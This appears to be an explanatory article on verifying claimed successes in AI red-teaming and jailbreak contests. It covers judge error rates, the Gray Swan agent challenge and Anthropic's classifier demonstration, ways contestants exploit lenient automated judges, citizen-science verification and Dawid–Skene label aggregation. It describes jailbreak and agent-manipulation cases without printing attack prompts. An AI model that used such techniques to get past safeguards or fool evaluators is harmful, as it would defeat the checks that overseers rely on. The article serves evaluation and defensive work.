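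| Rubric, or list of expected details, which a model applies | Technical answers | Experts' time to check the list, plus model fees | Rewards long replies that happen to mention the right details |
| Language model with written instructions | Open-ended replies | Often well under a cent per reply | Varies with the model under attack and the style of the reply |
| People with relevant expertise | Disputed, subtle or dangerous cases | Dollars per reply, or much more for specialists | Tiredness, gaps in knowledge and honest disagreement |

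Souly and colleagues could run and grade a dozen attacks on 313 requests, or about 3,750 replies, for less than $1. By contrast, they spent $2,500 on five non-specialist human labellers to rate 1,361 replies, or about $1.84 per reply.

Human judges also make errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports 95% agreement among three expert annotators, and 88% agreement between their majority verdict and the best of six automated judges. It recommends choosing a judge that rarely counts failed attacks as successes, even if that lowers the measured success rates of all attacks. This is good advice for contests in which most attempts fail.

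### How judge errors change the rate

The rate that a judge reports depends on its sensitivity, its specificity and the true success rate:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 1% of attempts work. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would report a success rate of about 5.9%, almost six times too high. A judge with only 70% sensitivity but 99.5% specificity would report 1.2%.

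Errors can also make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from both. It nevertheless reports success rates of 46% and 60%. Solving the equation with these figures shows why:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
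| Sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

An organiser who knows only that the judge is "80% accurate" can't tell that the difference comes from the judge.

Early research on jailbreaks often used judges that overrated how well attacks worked. Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 too high on average and tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. Four language-model judges with older instructions gave scores between 0.15 and 0.35 too high, while the researchers' own judge was only 0.01 too high. They found that attacks that got past a model's safety training often also made the model less capable, so judges that looked only for refusals missed many of the failures.

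Two years later, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models and found that success rates still depended heavily on the choice of judge. For one attack, which translated requests into less common languages, the measured success rate was 96.0% with a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with the language-model judge. The researchers reviewed 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

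But the language-model judge wasn't always the strictest. It gave the fiction-based attack a success rate of 37.3%, while the classifier gave it zero. The researchers had no human labels for these replies, so they couldn't tell which judge was right.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* does use human labels, and it reports much worse results for automated judges. The researchers collected 6,642 replies that one automated judge had called harmful. People rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the paper prints the percentages the other way round. The counts fit the paper's statement that the more harmful ratings were rarer. If they are right, people confirmed only 22% of that judge's positive verdicts. The researchers then tested four other judges on a set of these replies, half of them harmful and half harmless. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

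By contrast, *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks, reports an agreement score of 0.983 between GPT-4o and the majority verdict of three human experts. The samples probably explain much of the difference. The *DoubtProbe* sample was drawn at random from the replies to each type of attack, so it could include plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Everything in the *Coin Flip* sample had already fooled or convinced one judge.

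Contest submissions are more like the *Coin Flip* sample, because participants mostly submit replies that look successful. A judge's accuracy on random replies may therefore poorly predict its accuracy in a contest. However, all four *Coin Flip* judges date from 2024, and newer models may judge the same replies more accurately.

### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge, Gray Swan's 2025 contest for the UK AI Security Institute, combined several kinds of judge. From 8 March to 6 April, almost 2,000 people attacked agents in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical office and an online shop. The agents used 22 models, and the organisers hid the models' names. The model-by-model results from Gray Swan (2025) add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 chats.

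The $171,800 in prizes went to 161 people. The top five participants each had 924 successes that counted towards the leaderboard, so they were ranked by speed. Their identical totals suggest that they had broken every combination of model and behaviour available to them.

A program, a panel of three language models, or both judged each submission. The program checked for things like a forbidden tool call, and the panel read the whole conversation and decided by majority. Participants whose submissions failed could appeal to a stronger model a limited number of times each day, and could then ask the UK institute for a human ruling. The institute also helped calibrate the automated judges.

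*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes false successes that the organisers found when they later checked some accepted submissions by hand. One task was to make an agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. A participant passed by having it repeat a single French word that resembles an English one. Another task was to make an agent overcharge for insulin while knowing that this was wrong, but some participants passed by convincing the agent that the price was fair. In other cases, participants supplied the forbidden content themselves in disguised form.

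Appeals are unlikely to correct mistakes like these, because participants have a reason to appeal when the judge rejects a real success but not when it accepts a failure. The organisers published no figures on appeals, so this is an inference from incentives. Suppose participants submit 1,000 real successes and 9,000 failures, and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of the successes and wrongly accepts 5% of the failures. It then accepts 900 successes and 450 failures, a total of 1,350. If appeals restore 80 of the 100 rejected successes, the total rises to 1,430, which is further from the true 1,000. Appeals make the contest fairer to participants, but in this case they make the published rate less accurate. Participants may also appeal against correct rejections, which gives the judges another chance to accept a failure.

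The organisers' stricter judge for the benchmark was also a language model. The judging instructions in the paper tell it to score each conversation from 1 to 10, to give 5 or more only when the conversation clearly meets every criterion, and to choose the lower score when in doubt. The organisers then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, which gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840.

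Each combination had about 64 accepted successes on average, so the stricter judge could have rejected most of them and still left five. The paper doesn't give the share that judge rejected, so readers can't use the stricter check to estimate how many of the 62,000 successes were false.

The contest also produced several very different success rates:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | Successes divided by chats, for all models together |
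| 1.5% to 6.5% | Successes divided by chats, for each model |
| 12.7% | The overall average in the paper's breakdown by type of attack and behaviour |
| About 20% to 60% | Share of behaviours on which a model failed after one attack from the benchmark |
| Nearly 100% for most models | The same, after ten attacks |
| 100% | Share of behaviours that participants eventually produced on every model |

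The benchmark rates are high because the organisers replayed attacks that had already worked in the contest. The 12.7% is harder to explain. The paper divides it into 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the participant talks to the agent, and 27.1% for indirect ones. The overall rate for the two groups must fall between these figures, so they can't produce 3.5%. The 12.7% must therefore use different counts or weights from the 3.5%.

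The gap could come from counting by session instead of by chat, or from taking an equally weighted average of the success rates for separate behaviours. For example, if one behaviour had a 2% success rate in 90,000 chats and another had 20% in 10,000, the combined rate would be 3.8%, but the average of the two rates would be 11%. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

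### How contestants find a judge's mistakes

The formula for repeated attacks also applies to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures at random, a participant who submits 100 failures has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows this happening without anyone trying to deceive the judge. One automated attack makes small random changes to a request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. On one model, this attack had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives.

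Participants who see the verdicts can do better than chance because they learn which kinds of failed attempt the judge accepts. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty, a language model compared each answer with a list of expected details. For most of the programme, participants could submit, find out which answers had passed, and try once more. In the most successful reports, participants mainly reworded the questions to seem harmless or drew out very long answers that mentioned more of the listed details. The researchers concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers.

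A judge's specificity can fall during a contest even though the judge hasn't changed. Suppose it wrongly accepts only one kind of failure, which makes up one in every 200 failures at the start, so its specificity is 99.5%. If a participant notices the mistake and submits 50 more failures of the same kind, the judge will accept all 50.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted replies for each behaviour before counting it as broken. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies at random, the chance of a false success in 100 failed replies drops from 63% to 26% when the rule requires two accepted replies, and to 8% when it requires three. But this gives little protection against a participant who has found a consistent weakness in the judge, because the same trick will work two or three times.

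A better defence is to use a second judge to award prizes and calculate the published success rate, and to keep its individual verdicts hidden until the contest ends. The second judge should also work differently from the first, or participants may fool both by learning to fool one. Organisers can also limit submissions or delay verdicts, though this makes it harder for participants to improve real attacks.

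### Anthropic's public demonstration

Anthropic's next test of the classifiers had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a protected version of Claude to answer the questions in detail. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The company's announcement of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports the results.

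Four participants passed every level, all on the last two days Anthropic had planned for the test. They were 0.03% of the 13,960 people who tried the demonstration, but 1.2% of the 339 who passed at least one level, the group on which Anthropic based its main figures. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the number of participants as 339 without mentioning the others.

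Claude graded each answer by checking whether it shared enough detail with an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic didn't report any of the four complete passes as false, but it ruled that only one participant had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's case borderline, partly because the participant had supplied parts of the answer to the last question. That answer might have failed in Gray Swan's contest, which barred participants from supplying forbidden content. HackerOne said the other two had used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including extra prizes for the two who had not met the original terms.

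The grading errors Anthropic reported were wrong rejections. The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result on a second run. It also regraded the answers of two people who passed the seventh level but not the eighth. It didn't describe a similar review of accepted answers at the earlier levels, so some of those passes could have been false.

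Using several levels reduces the effect of random grading errors on the final result. One grading error can get someone past a level, but eight in a row are very unlikely unless the same weakness in the grader works on every question. The number of people who finished is therefore more trustworthy than the number who passed the first level.

The grader also made the attackers' task easier than it would be in real life. Anthropic pointed out that participants found out immediately whether an answer had passed, whereas a criminal could test one only by following its instructions.

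### Testing the judge before the contest

An organiser can estimate a judge's specificity by giving it known failures and counting how many it accepts. If it accepts none of 300, its error rate on that kind of failure is probably below 1%, because a judge with a 1% error rate would reject all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

Most of the failed attacks in the test set should be near misses, since plain refusals would make the judge look better than it is. Some should come from people the organiser pays to fool the judge. The organisers of the 2025 contest concluded that it would have helped to test the judge more beforehand and to give it examples of submissions that pass only on a technicality. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and type of attack, which requires a separate set of test cases for each.

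Measuring a judge's sensitivity requires known successes, which can be hard to find when the models are well defended. Few of Souly and colleagues' attacks worked on the three models they had chosen, so they added a fourth that had no safety training and often gave detailed harmful answers. This let them check whether the judges recognised such answers.

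## Choosing which claims to check

People can't check every verdict an automated judge gives. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena submitted 67,634 claims. Souly and colleagues paid non-specialist labellers about $1.84 per reply. At that price, one human verdict on each claim would have cost about $124,000, three times the contest's prize pool. An organiser therefore has to choose which claims people will check.

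Citizen science projects, in which volunteers report wildlife sightings or classify images for researchers, have the same problem. *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data* (Baker, Drury and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 259 such projects and identified how 142 of them checked their records. Experts did this in 118 projects, other volunteers in 24 and software in 14, and some projects combined these methods. Every project that used software also checked some records in another way. A review of 61 mosquito studies, *The role of citizen science in mosquito-borne disease surveillance and control* (2026), similarly found that experts led the checking in 33 studies and that only three used software alone.

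Experts are slow, so Baker and colleagues recommend that software or volunteers check most records and pass the doubtful ones to experts. This catches false records only if they look doubtful to the software or volunteers.

### Automatic filters followed by experts

eBird, a database run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, holds more than two billion bird sightings. Most have no photograph or recording. As eBird explains, local experts set the largest count they would expect of each species at each time of year. In Lubbock County, Texas, the filter flags any report of more than 10 Chihuahuan ravens, or of more than 50 horned larks in June. The limit for common ravens is zero all year, so the filter flags every one.

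The person reporting a flagged bird has to add details, and the sighting stays hidden from the public until a volunteer reviewer has considered the evidence. Reviewers expect more evidence for a species never before recorded in the area than for a common bird out of season. Sightings within the limits appear without review, although experienced users can later report a photograph that shows the wrong species.

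A red-team organiser could similarly flag a claimed success against a model that no one else has broken, or 40 claims from one person in ten minutes. The organiser should check flagged claims and never reject them automatically. Baker and colleagues warn that filters can reject correct sightings when a species moves into a new area. In a red-teaming contest, the most unusual claims may include the most valuable discoveries.

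In *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects* (2026), Streby and three anonymous colleagues tested eBird's system with fake sightings. In 2017 they created 196 accounts and gave each a history of ordinary reports. They then gave each account one sighting slightly outside the expected area or season. A university ethics board later barred them from using about half of these unusual sightings, which left 93.

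| Fake sightings | Submitted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Within eBird's limits | 19,295 | 19,295 (100%) |
| Just outside them | 93 | 27 (29%) |

eBird's system kept out 71% of the fake reports it flagged, but only 0.3% of all the fakes. Some of those it kept out may only have been waiting for a reviewer. Streby and colleagues designed nearly all their reports to look ordinary, so the results show what a careful liar can get past the filter, not how many of eBird's other records are false.

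Streby and colleagues conclude that the database mostly reflects what eBird already expected. They also treat 29% as the highest acceptance rate for true sightings outside the limits, but all of their sightings were fake, and a real observer might have had a photograph. In a comment on the preprint (2026), Alexander Lin-Moore objected that the system had worked as intended by catching most of the flagged fakes, and that the broader conclusions went far beyond the data.

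Other evidence suggests that the database is still useful. UC Davis's *Can Citizen Science be Trusted?* reports that eBird and another platform, iNaturalist, showed similar seasonal patterns for over 97% of 254 bird species in Northern California and Nevada. iNaturalist checks its records differently, so eBird's filters are unlikely to have created these patterns on their own. But seasonal patterns can remain visible despite many false reports, so this agreement offers less reassurance about a competition, where one false claim can decide a prize.

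The eBird team's paper, *Taking a 'Big Data' approach to data quality* (Kelling, Fink and colleagues, 2015), gives no results on how well the checks at submission work. The number of records a filter flags can't show this, because it leaves out the false records that the filter missed.

### Agreement and random audits

iNaturalist collects photographs and sound recordings of all kinds of wildlife, and its users identify the species. A record becomes "Research Grade" when it has the required details, such as a date and place, and at least two identifications, with more than two-thirds in agreement. The platform also checks random samples of its records, which shows how often the agreed answer is right.

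*We estimate the accuracy of Research Grade observations to be 95% correct!* (2024) describes an audit in which iNaturalist staff drew 1,000 records at random. For each record, they invited users who had been the first to identify that species or group at least three times, with others then supporting the identification. The 887 users who took part checked 96% of the sample, with an average of four people per record. Of the 534 Research Grade records, they found 13 incorrect and 14 uncertain. Accuracy was therefore between 95%, if every uncertain record was wrong, and almost 98%, if every one was right.

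iNaturalist's second audit put the accuracy of Research Grade records at 97%, compared with 79% for records still waiting for agreement. Its third, with 10,000 records, gave 95%, as did the fourth, according to *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024). A separate study had 50 experts check plant records from three national parks in Western Australia. Botany One's *The wisdom of green thumbed crowds brings expertise to Western Australia* reports that 97% of the Research Grade records were correct.

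These averages depend heavily on species that are common and easy to recognise. In the third audit, accuracy for common European fungi was only 81% (95% confidence interval 68% to 91%). The first audit included only six Research Grade fungi, too few to reveal the problem. An audit of a contest could likewise miss a high error rate on a rare type of attack.

The auditors could also see the earlier identifications, so some may have agreed with identifications they couldn't have made themselves. Several users asked iNaturalist to hide the earlier identifications, as Scott Loarie of iNaturalist (2017) had proposed for an experiment with experts. Another user replied that museum experts routinely see the old labels on the specimens they review. Seeing the labels may help an expert identify one specimen as well as possible, but an auditor influenced by them will underestimate how many are wrong.

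Galaxy Zoo, which asks volunteers to sort pictures of galaxies by shape, collects many independent classifications of each picture and gives less weight to volunteers who often disagree with the others. Repetition quickly reduces random mistakes. If each person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Two people, with a third to settle disagreements, are right 90% of the time and need an average of 2.3 classifications per picture.

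Repeated grading doesn't help when the graders make the same mistake. Five graders who misread a rule in the same way will agree on the wrong answer, and a weighting system based on agreement would give less weight to a sixth who read it correctly. Statistical models of grader quality can deal with some of these problems.

Contestants shouldn't give these verdicts on one another's claims, because someone in eleventh place gains a lot if the person in tenth loses a claim. iNaturalist users have little to gain from rejecting another user's identification of a beetle. The organiser can use the same method with paid graders who have no stake in the result.

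### Rankings and contests among volunteers

Some citizen science projects reward volunteers for how much they contribute. Old Weather, whose volunteers copied weather readings from ships' logbooks, gave higher naval ranks to people who transcribed more pages. eBird publishes live rankings and offers prizes, usually for the quantity of reports. Streby and colleagues argue that this encourages dishonesty, especially now that some employers ask to see applicants' eBird profiles. Their experiment didn't test this plausible claim, because they didn't compare volunteers who saw rankings with those who didn't.

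The City Nature Challenge is an annual contest in which cities compete to record wildlife, mostly on iNaturalist. In *Accuracy Experiment* (2026), a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, one user who identifies difficult plants wrote that this and a similar event leave records that are hard or impossible to identify. Some of the people who made them had left the site years earlier, so nobody could ask them for another photograph. This is one person's experience, but a red-team contest could have the same problem if it waits until after the deadline to ask for missing evidence.

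The discussion began because newer records in iNaturalist's latest audit seemed less accurate than older ones. Contests might have contributed by attracting beginners. But other users pointed out that people have had longer to correct older records, and that the sample included very few records from some years. A fair test would compare contest records with ordinary records of the same age, from the same places and of similar species.

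The accuracy of Research Grade records stayed between 95% and 97% in the four audits from early 2024, even though the database includes records from contests. This is mildly reassuring, but the overall figure could hide much lower accuracy among contest records. If contest records made up 5% of the total and were 80% accurate, while the rest were 96% accurate, the overall figure would still be 95.2%. Most records that nobody can identify would also fail to reach Research Grade, so they wouldn't affect this figure.

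Competition can also encourage checking. *The CrowdWater game* presents a game as a way to make volunteers' reports of water levels more accurate. A contest could similarly reward people for finding flaws in the automated judge, as long as it paid them separately from the leaderboard. But iNaturalist warned in *Identification Quality Experiment Update* that scoring people on their identifications might turn the process into a game and undermine it.

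### How red teaming differs from birdwatching

A red-team organiser can log the whole attempt and read exactly what happened, whereas someone reviewing a bird sighting that nobody photographed can only judge whether the description is convincing and the sighting plausible. The organiser can also run the attack again, provided that the log includes the model version, its settings and any web pages or emails that the agent read.

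One failed replay doesn't make a claim false, because a replay only tests whether the attack works again. The log shows whether it worked when the participant tried it.

Red-team claims are easier to check than bird sightings because they come with better evidence, but red-teamers are more likely than eBird users to try to get around the checks. Contests recruit them for their skill at defeating filters and sometimes pay them thousands of dollars for it. If participants learn that the organiser checks anyone who makes more than 20 claims an hour, some will stop at 20, so organisers should keep the exact limits secret.

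A good record may justify checking a participant less often, but it shouldn't exempt them from checks. Of the projects that Baker and colleagues reviewed, only 13 were known to consider the expertise of the person reporting, compared with 105 that considered the species. *Identifying, reducing, and communicating uncertainty in community science* describes conflicting evidence on whether expertise prevents false reports of rare species. One study found that more skilled observers made more of them, and another found no difference. Both found more false reports for rare species than for common ones. Streby and colleagues' fake accounts show how easily someone can build an ordinary-looking history before submitting a doubtful claim.

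### Why checking risky claims can't give the overall rate

Suppose 2,000 claims remain after the organiser has checked those that decide prizes. Software flags 300 of them as high-risk, and 60% of these are false. Of the other 1,700, 10% are false. That makes 180 false claims in the high-risk group and 170 in the other, a total of 350, or 17.5% of the 2,000. The organiser can check 200.

| How the organiser uses 200 checks | False claims found, on average | Share of checked claims that are false |
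|---|---|---|
| All on high-risk claims | 120 | 60% |
| At random from all 2,000 claims | 35 | 17.5% |
| 100 at random from each group | 70 | 35% |

Checking only high-risk claims finds more than three times as many false ones as checking at random. But the organiser learns nothing about the other 1,700 claims, which contain almost half of the false ones. It would be a serious error to publish 60% as the overall share of false claims or to assume that every unflagged claim was true.

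Splitting the checks finds twice as many false claims as a random sample and still lets the organiser estimate the overall share of false claims. The organiser has to weight each group by its size, because the raw 35% gives the high-risk claims too much influence. The estimate works only if a computer chooses the claims at random within each group. If graders pick the ones that look interesting, nobody can tell how well their choices represent the rest.

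Besides supporting the estimate, random checks can catch a participant who has learned to avoid every warning sign.

### A procedure for contests

The organiser's own system should log every attempt, including abandoned ones, because participants who supply their own evidence can leave out the failures. The log also lets the organiser look for successes that nobody claimed. Christopher Wood, in testimony to the Canadian Parliament, suggested that false reports get most of the attention in birdwatching but missed birds are a bigger problem.

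The next step is to remove duplicates. eBird's reviewers hide one of two checklists when the same person has reported the same birds at the same time. The equivalent in a contest is a run that a participant has submitted twice. A reworded attack is a new attempt, so it should stay in the log, but the organiser can group it with the original and count the group once towards a prize.

Deleting reworded attacks can badly distort the success rate if the organiser deletes only the successful ones. Suppose a participant tries 50 versions of an attack and 10 succeed, a rate of 20%. If the organiser deletes nine successes as repeats but keeps all 40 failures, the rate falls to 1 in 41, or 2.4%, although the model is no safer.

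People should then check every claim that could decide a prize, which may mean checking participants who aren't currently in a winning position. Suppose that the top three participants win equal prizes:

| Participant | Successes accepted by the automated judge | Successes upheld by experts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 52 |
| B | 55 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 45 |
| D | 48 | 44 |
| E | 40 | Not checked |

An organiser who checked only A, B and C would give a prize to B, who has 30 real successes, although D has 44. The organiser should keep checking down the ranking until the next person couldn't win even if experts upheld all of their claims. Here that person is E, who has at most 40 successes, so experts need to check 213 claims. Appeals to the automated judge have to finish first, because they could raise E's total. If a contest pays for every success, every claim affects a payment, so the organiser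 can't skip any.

After that, people check the flagged claims and random samples of everything else. For a contest with 40,000 attempts after the removal of duplicates, including 3,000 claims, the plan might look like this:

| Group | Attempts | Number to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that could decide a prize | 213 | All 213 |
| Other claims that software has flagged | 300 | All 300 |
| Remaining claims | 2,487 | 300 at random |
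| Attempts that nobody claimed | 37,000 | 500 at random |
| Total | 40,000 | 1,313 |

With two graders for each attempt and a third for the 20% on which they disagree, this would take about 2,890 verdicts and cost about $5,300 at $1.84 each. Getting one verdict on every claim would cost about $5,500 but would not detect unclaimed successes. Specialist graders would cost far more in both cases.

The graders should see the attempts in random order, without the participant's name, rank or prize, the automated verdict, or any sign of whether the participant claimed a success. The organiser should also remove usernames from the prompts, since some participants may sign their work. The graders shouldn't see each other's verdicts until both have finished. Reputation can influence even people who mean to be fair. In *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, another forum discussion, a user from southern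 Africa described a culture of agreeing with local experts because of their reputation.

The organiser should then use the graders' findings to update the automatic checks. When eBird changes a filter, it runs all the old records from that region through the new version. Similarly, a contest organiser who discovers a new way of fooling the judge can search the log for earlier claims by any contestant that used the same trick. Graders have already checked the claims that decide prizes, but they may have missed the trick too, so any of those claims that used it need a second check before anyone is paid. The organiser should also keep the original verdicts, so that people can see how much of any change in the success rate came from the new rule.

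## Combining graders who disagree

When several people and programs grade the same attempt, their verdicts will sometimes conflict. The organiser then has to combine them into one verdict or accept that there isn't one. The obvious method is a majority vote, which works when graders make independent mistakes at similar rates but can fail badly when some graders are much more lenient than others.

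Suppose 30% of a group of attempts truly succeeded, and three graders judge each attempt. The claimant is the participant who made the attempt.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | 98% | 50% |
| Lenient grader | 95% | 55% |
| Careful grader | 90% | 90% |

The claimant and the lenient grader each mark about half of the failed attempts as successes, so they often outvote the careful grader. If all three make mistakes independently, a majority vote counts 27.5% of the failures as successes. Out of 1,000 attempts, of which 300 succeeded, it reports about 490 successes. The vote is correct on about 81% of attempts, compared with about 90% for the careful grader alone.

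Now take an attempt that the claimant and the lenient grader call a success and the careful grader calls a failure. The probability of getting these three verdicts is:

- if the attempt succeeded: 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.0931
- if the attempt failed: 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.2025

Bayes' rule combines these figures with the 30% of attempts that succeed overall:

probability of success = (0.3 × 0.0931) / (0.3 × 0.0931 + 0.7 × 0.2025) = 16%

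The majority voted for success, but the attempt probably failed. A lenient grader's success verdicts are weak evidence because the grader gives so many of them, but a failure verdict is strong evidence because the grader rejects only 5% of real successes. Even if the lenient grader is the only one to say failure, the probability of success is only 41%. An organiser who accepted every attempt with a probability of success above 50% would accept only those that all three graders called successes, and would be right about 94% of the time.

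### The Dawid–Skene model

This calculation needs each grader's error rates, which the organiser usually doesn't know. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate them from the verdicts alone. Dawid and Skene were working on patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unavailable.

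Their model makes three assumptions. Each item has one true label, which nobody sees. Each grader has a fixed error table, which gives the probability of each verdict for each true label. Given an item's true label, graders make mistakes independently of each other.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the error table consists of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, set out this version. Let *p* be the share of attempts that truly succeeded. For attempt *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the probability of the observed verdicts if the attempt succeeded, and *b*ᵢ their probability if it failed. The probability that the attempt succeeded is then:

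μᵢ = *pa*ᵢ / (*pa*ᵢ + (1 − *p*)*b*ᵢ)

The method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error tables:

1. Set each μᵢ to the share of graders who called attempt *i* a success.
2. Estimate *p* as the average of all the μᵢ.
3. Estimate each grader's sensitivity by adding up μᵢ over the attempts that the grader called successes, then dividing by the total of μᵢ over everything the grader saw. Estimate specificity in the same way, using 1 − μᵢ and the attempts that the grader called failures.
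4. Recalculate every μᵢ with the new estimates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three attempts currently have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and a grader marked only the first two as successes. The grader's estimated sensitivity is (0.9 + 0.6) / 1.6, or 94%. The estimated specificity is 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9), or 64%.

The first estimates can be poor because they start from a vote. If the verdicts on 1,000 attempts exactly matched the proportions predicted by the three graders' error tables, the first round would put the true success rate at 53%, the careful grader's sensitivity at 59%, and the disputed attempt's chance of success at 73%. Later rounds gradually lower that chance to 16%. The method can identify the careful grader because the other two graders' verdicts correlate more strongly with the careful grader's than with each other's. Dawid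 and Skene describe the procedure in their abstract as "slow but sure".

With yes-or-no verdicts, the method needs at least three graders. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, which uses three radiologists as its example, explains that two fallible observers aren't enough to estimate error rates. Two graders produce four combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns. Three graders give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. An organiser who has two human verdicts on each attempt could use the automated judge as the third grader if its mistakes are independent of theirs.

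### Hard items, spammers and saboteurs

Dawid and Skene's model treats every true failure as equally hard to recognise, although a plain refusal is much easier to grade than a near miss. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added item difficulty in a model called GLAD. The probability that a grader is right is:

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the grader's skill and β is how easy the item is. A grader with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 62% when β is 0.25. In a simulation where half the images were hard, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of them, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote.

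But GLAD gives each grader only one skill score, so it assumes that graders recognise successes and failures equally well. It can't represent a lenient grader, which is a serious drawback in a contest where leniency is the main problem.

Other extensions look for graders whose verdicts are worthless. Raykar and Yu define a spammer as someone whose verdicts don't depend on the truth, and score each grader as:

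(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The careful grader scores 0.64, the lenient grader 0.25 and the claimant 0.23. A grader who calls everything a failure scores 0, despite being 99% accurate in a contest where 1% of attempts succeed. A grader with 10% sensitivity and 10% specificity scores 0.64, the same as the careful grader, because their verdicts are useful once reversed. Raykar and Yu's algorithm repeatedly removes the spammers it detects and re-estimates the labels from the remaining graders' verdicts.

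Saboteurs may follow a pattern that no error table can describe. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, look for people who often disagree with the rest. If four graders call an attempt a failure and one calls it a success, their simpler method gives the four a penalty of 1/4 each and the fifth a penalty of 1, then averages each person's penalties. In tests on five real datasets, removing up to ten suspect workers improved the accuracy of standard methods by 9.8% on average.

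This approach requires most graders to be honest. Jagabathula and colleagues also proved that sophisticated saboteurs can make themselves indistinguishable from an equal number of perfectly reliable workers.

Being in a minority is also poor evidence of bad grading. In the example, all three graders would receive an average penalty of about two-thirds on the attempts that divide them, although one is much better than the others. An organiser should therefore read a suspected grader's verdicts before removing that grader.

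### Results on real crowds

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared 17 methods on five datasets from real crowdsourcing platforms. In four of the datasets, workers were asked to choose a label.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching product descriptions | 89.66% | 93.66% | 92.20% |
| Recognising positive sentiment | 93.31% | 96.00% | 95.20% |
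| First task with more than two labels | 54.19% | 61.30% | 53.59% |
| Second task with more than two labels | 36.04% | 36.05% | 36.47% |

No method was consistently best. Dawid–Skene and two of its extensions generally did well on these four datasets, whereas modelling difficulty added little and took much longer to compute. Some elaborate methods did worse than a simple vote, including one that was right about only 65% of the product pairs.

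The product task most resembles a red-teaming contest, because only 12% of the pairs were true matches. Someone who answered "no match" every time would have been 88% accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore also used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported matches that were real with the share of real matches found. Dawid–Skene scored 72%, compared with 59% for the vote and 60% for GLAD. Workers were good at rejecting false matches but often missed true ones, and only methods with separate error rates for the two could make full use of that difference.

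The product task had three answers for each pair. Zheng and colleagues recommend a majority vote, which is simple and gives reasonable results, when each item has more than about 20 answers. In the fifth dataset, workers scored emotions from −100 to 100, and the plain average did best. An organiser who asks graders to rate severity on a scale may therefore gain nothing from a more complicated method.

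### When claimants choose what to submit

Unlike the workers in these datasets, who graded other people's material, claimants grade their own attempts, and in many contests they submit only those that look successful. The organiser then receives only success verdicts from each claimant, and so cannot estimate the claimant's specificity, which is the share of failed attempts the claimant would correctly label as failures.

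A better method is to leave out the claimant's verdict and set *p* to the share of claims that are true. In the example, claimants claim 294 of the 300 successes and 350 of the 700 failures, so *p* is 46%. The other two graders' verdicts then bring the probability that the disputed claim is true back to 16%. The organiser would have to estimate the 46% from other evidence, such as checks by the expert panel.

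Even when participants rate every attempt, they misjudge some kinds of attempt more often than others. A participant with 50% specificity might recognise every plain refusal as a failure but only one near miss in five. If the lenient grader also mistakes the same near misses for successes, their errors will be correlated even if they never communicate. The model would wrongly count their agreement as independent evidence.

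A related problem arises when graders choose which items to label. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) found that the most active workers tended to be less accurate in two of four datasets. They weighted each label by the inverse of the estimated probability that the worker would label that item, which reduces the influence of very active workers. The best setting raised Dawid–Skene's accuracy on one dataset from 75.7% to 79.8% with two labels per item, but made almost no difference with eight. The method was also robust when the researchers added spammers and colluding workers.

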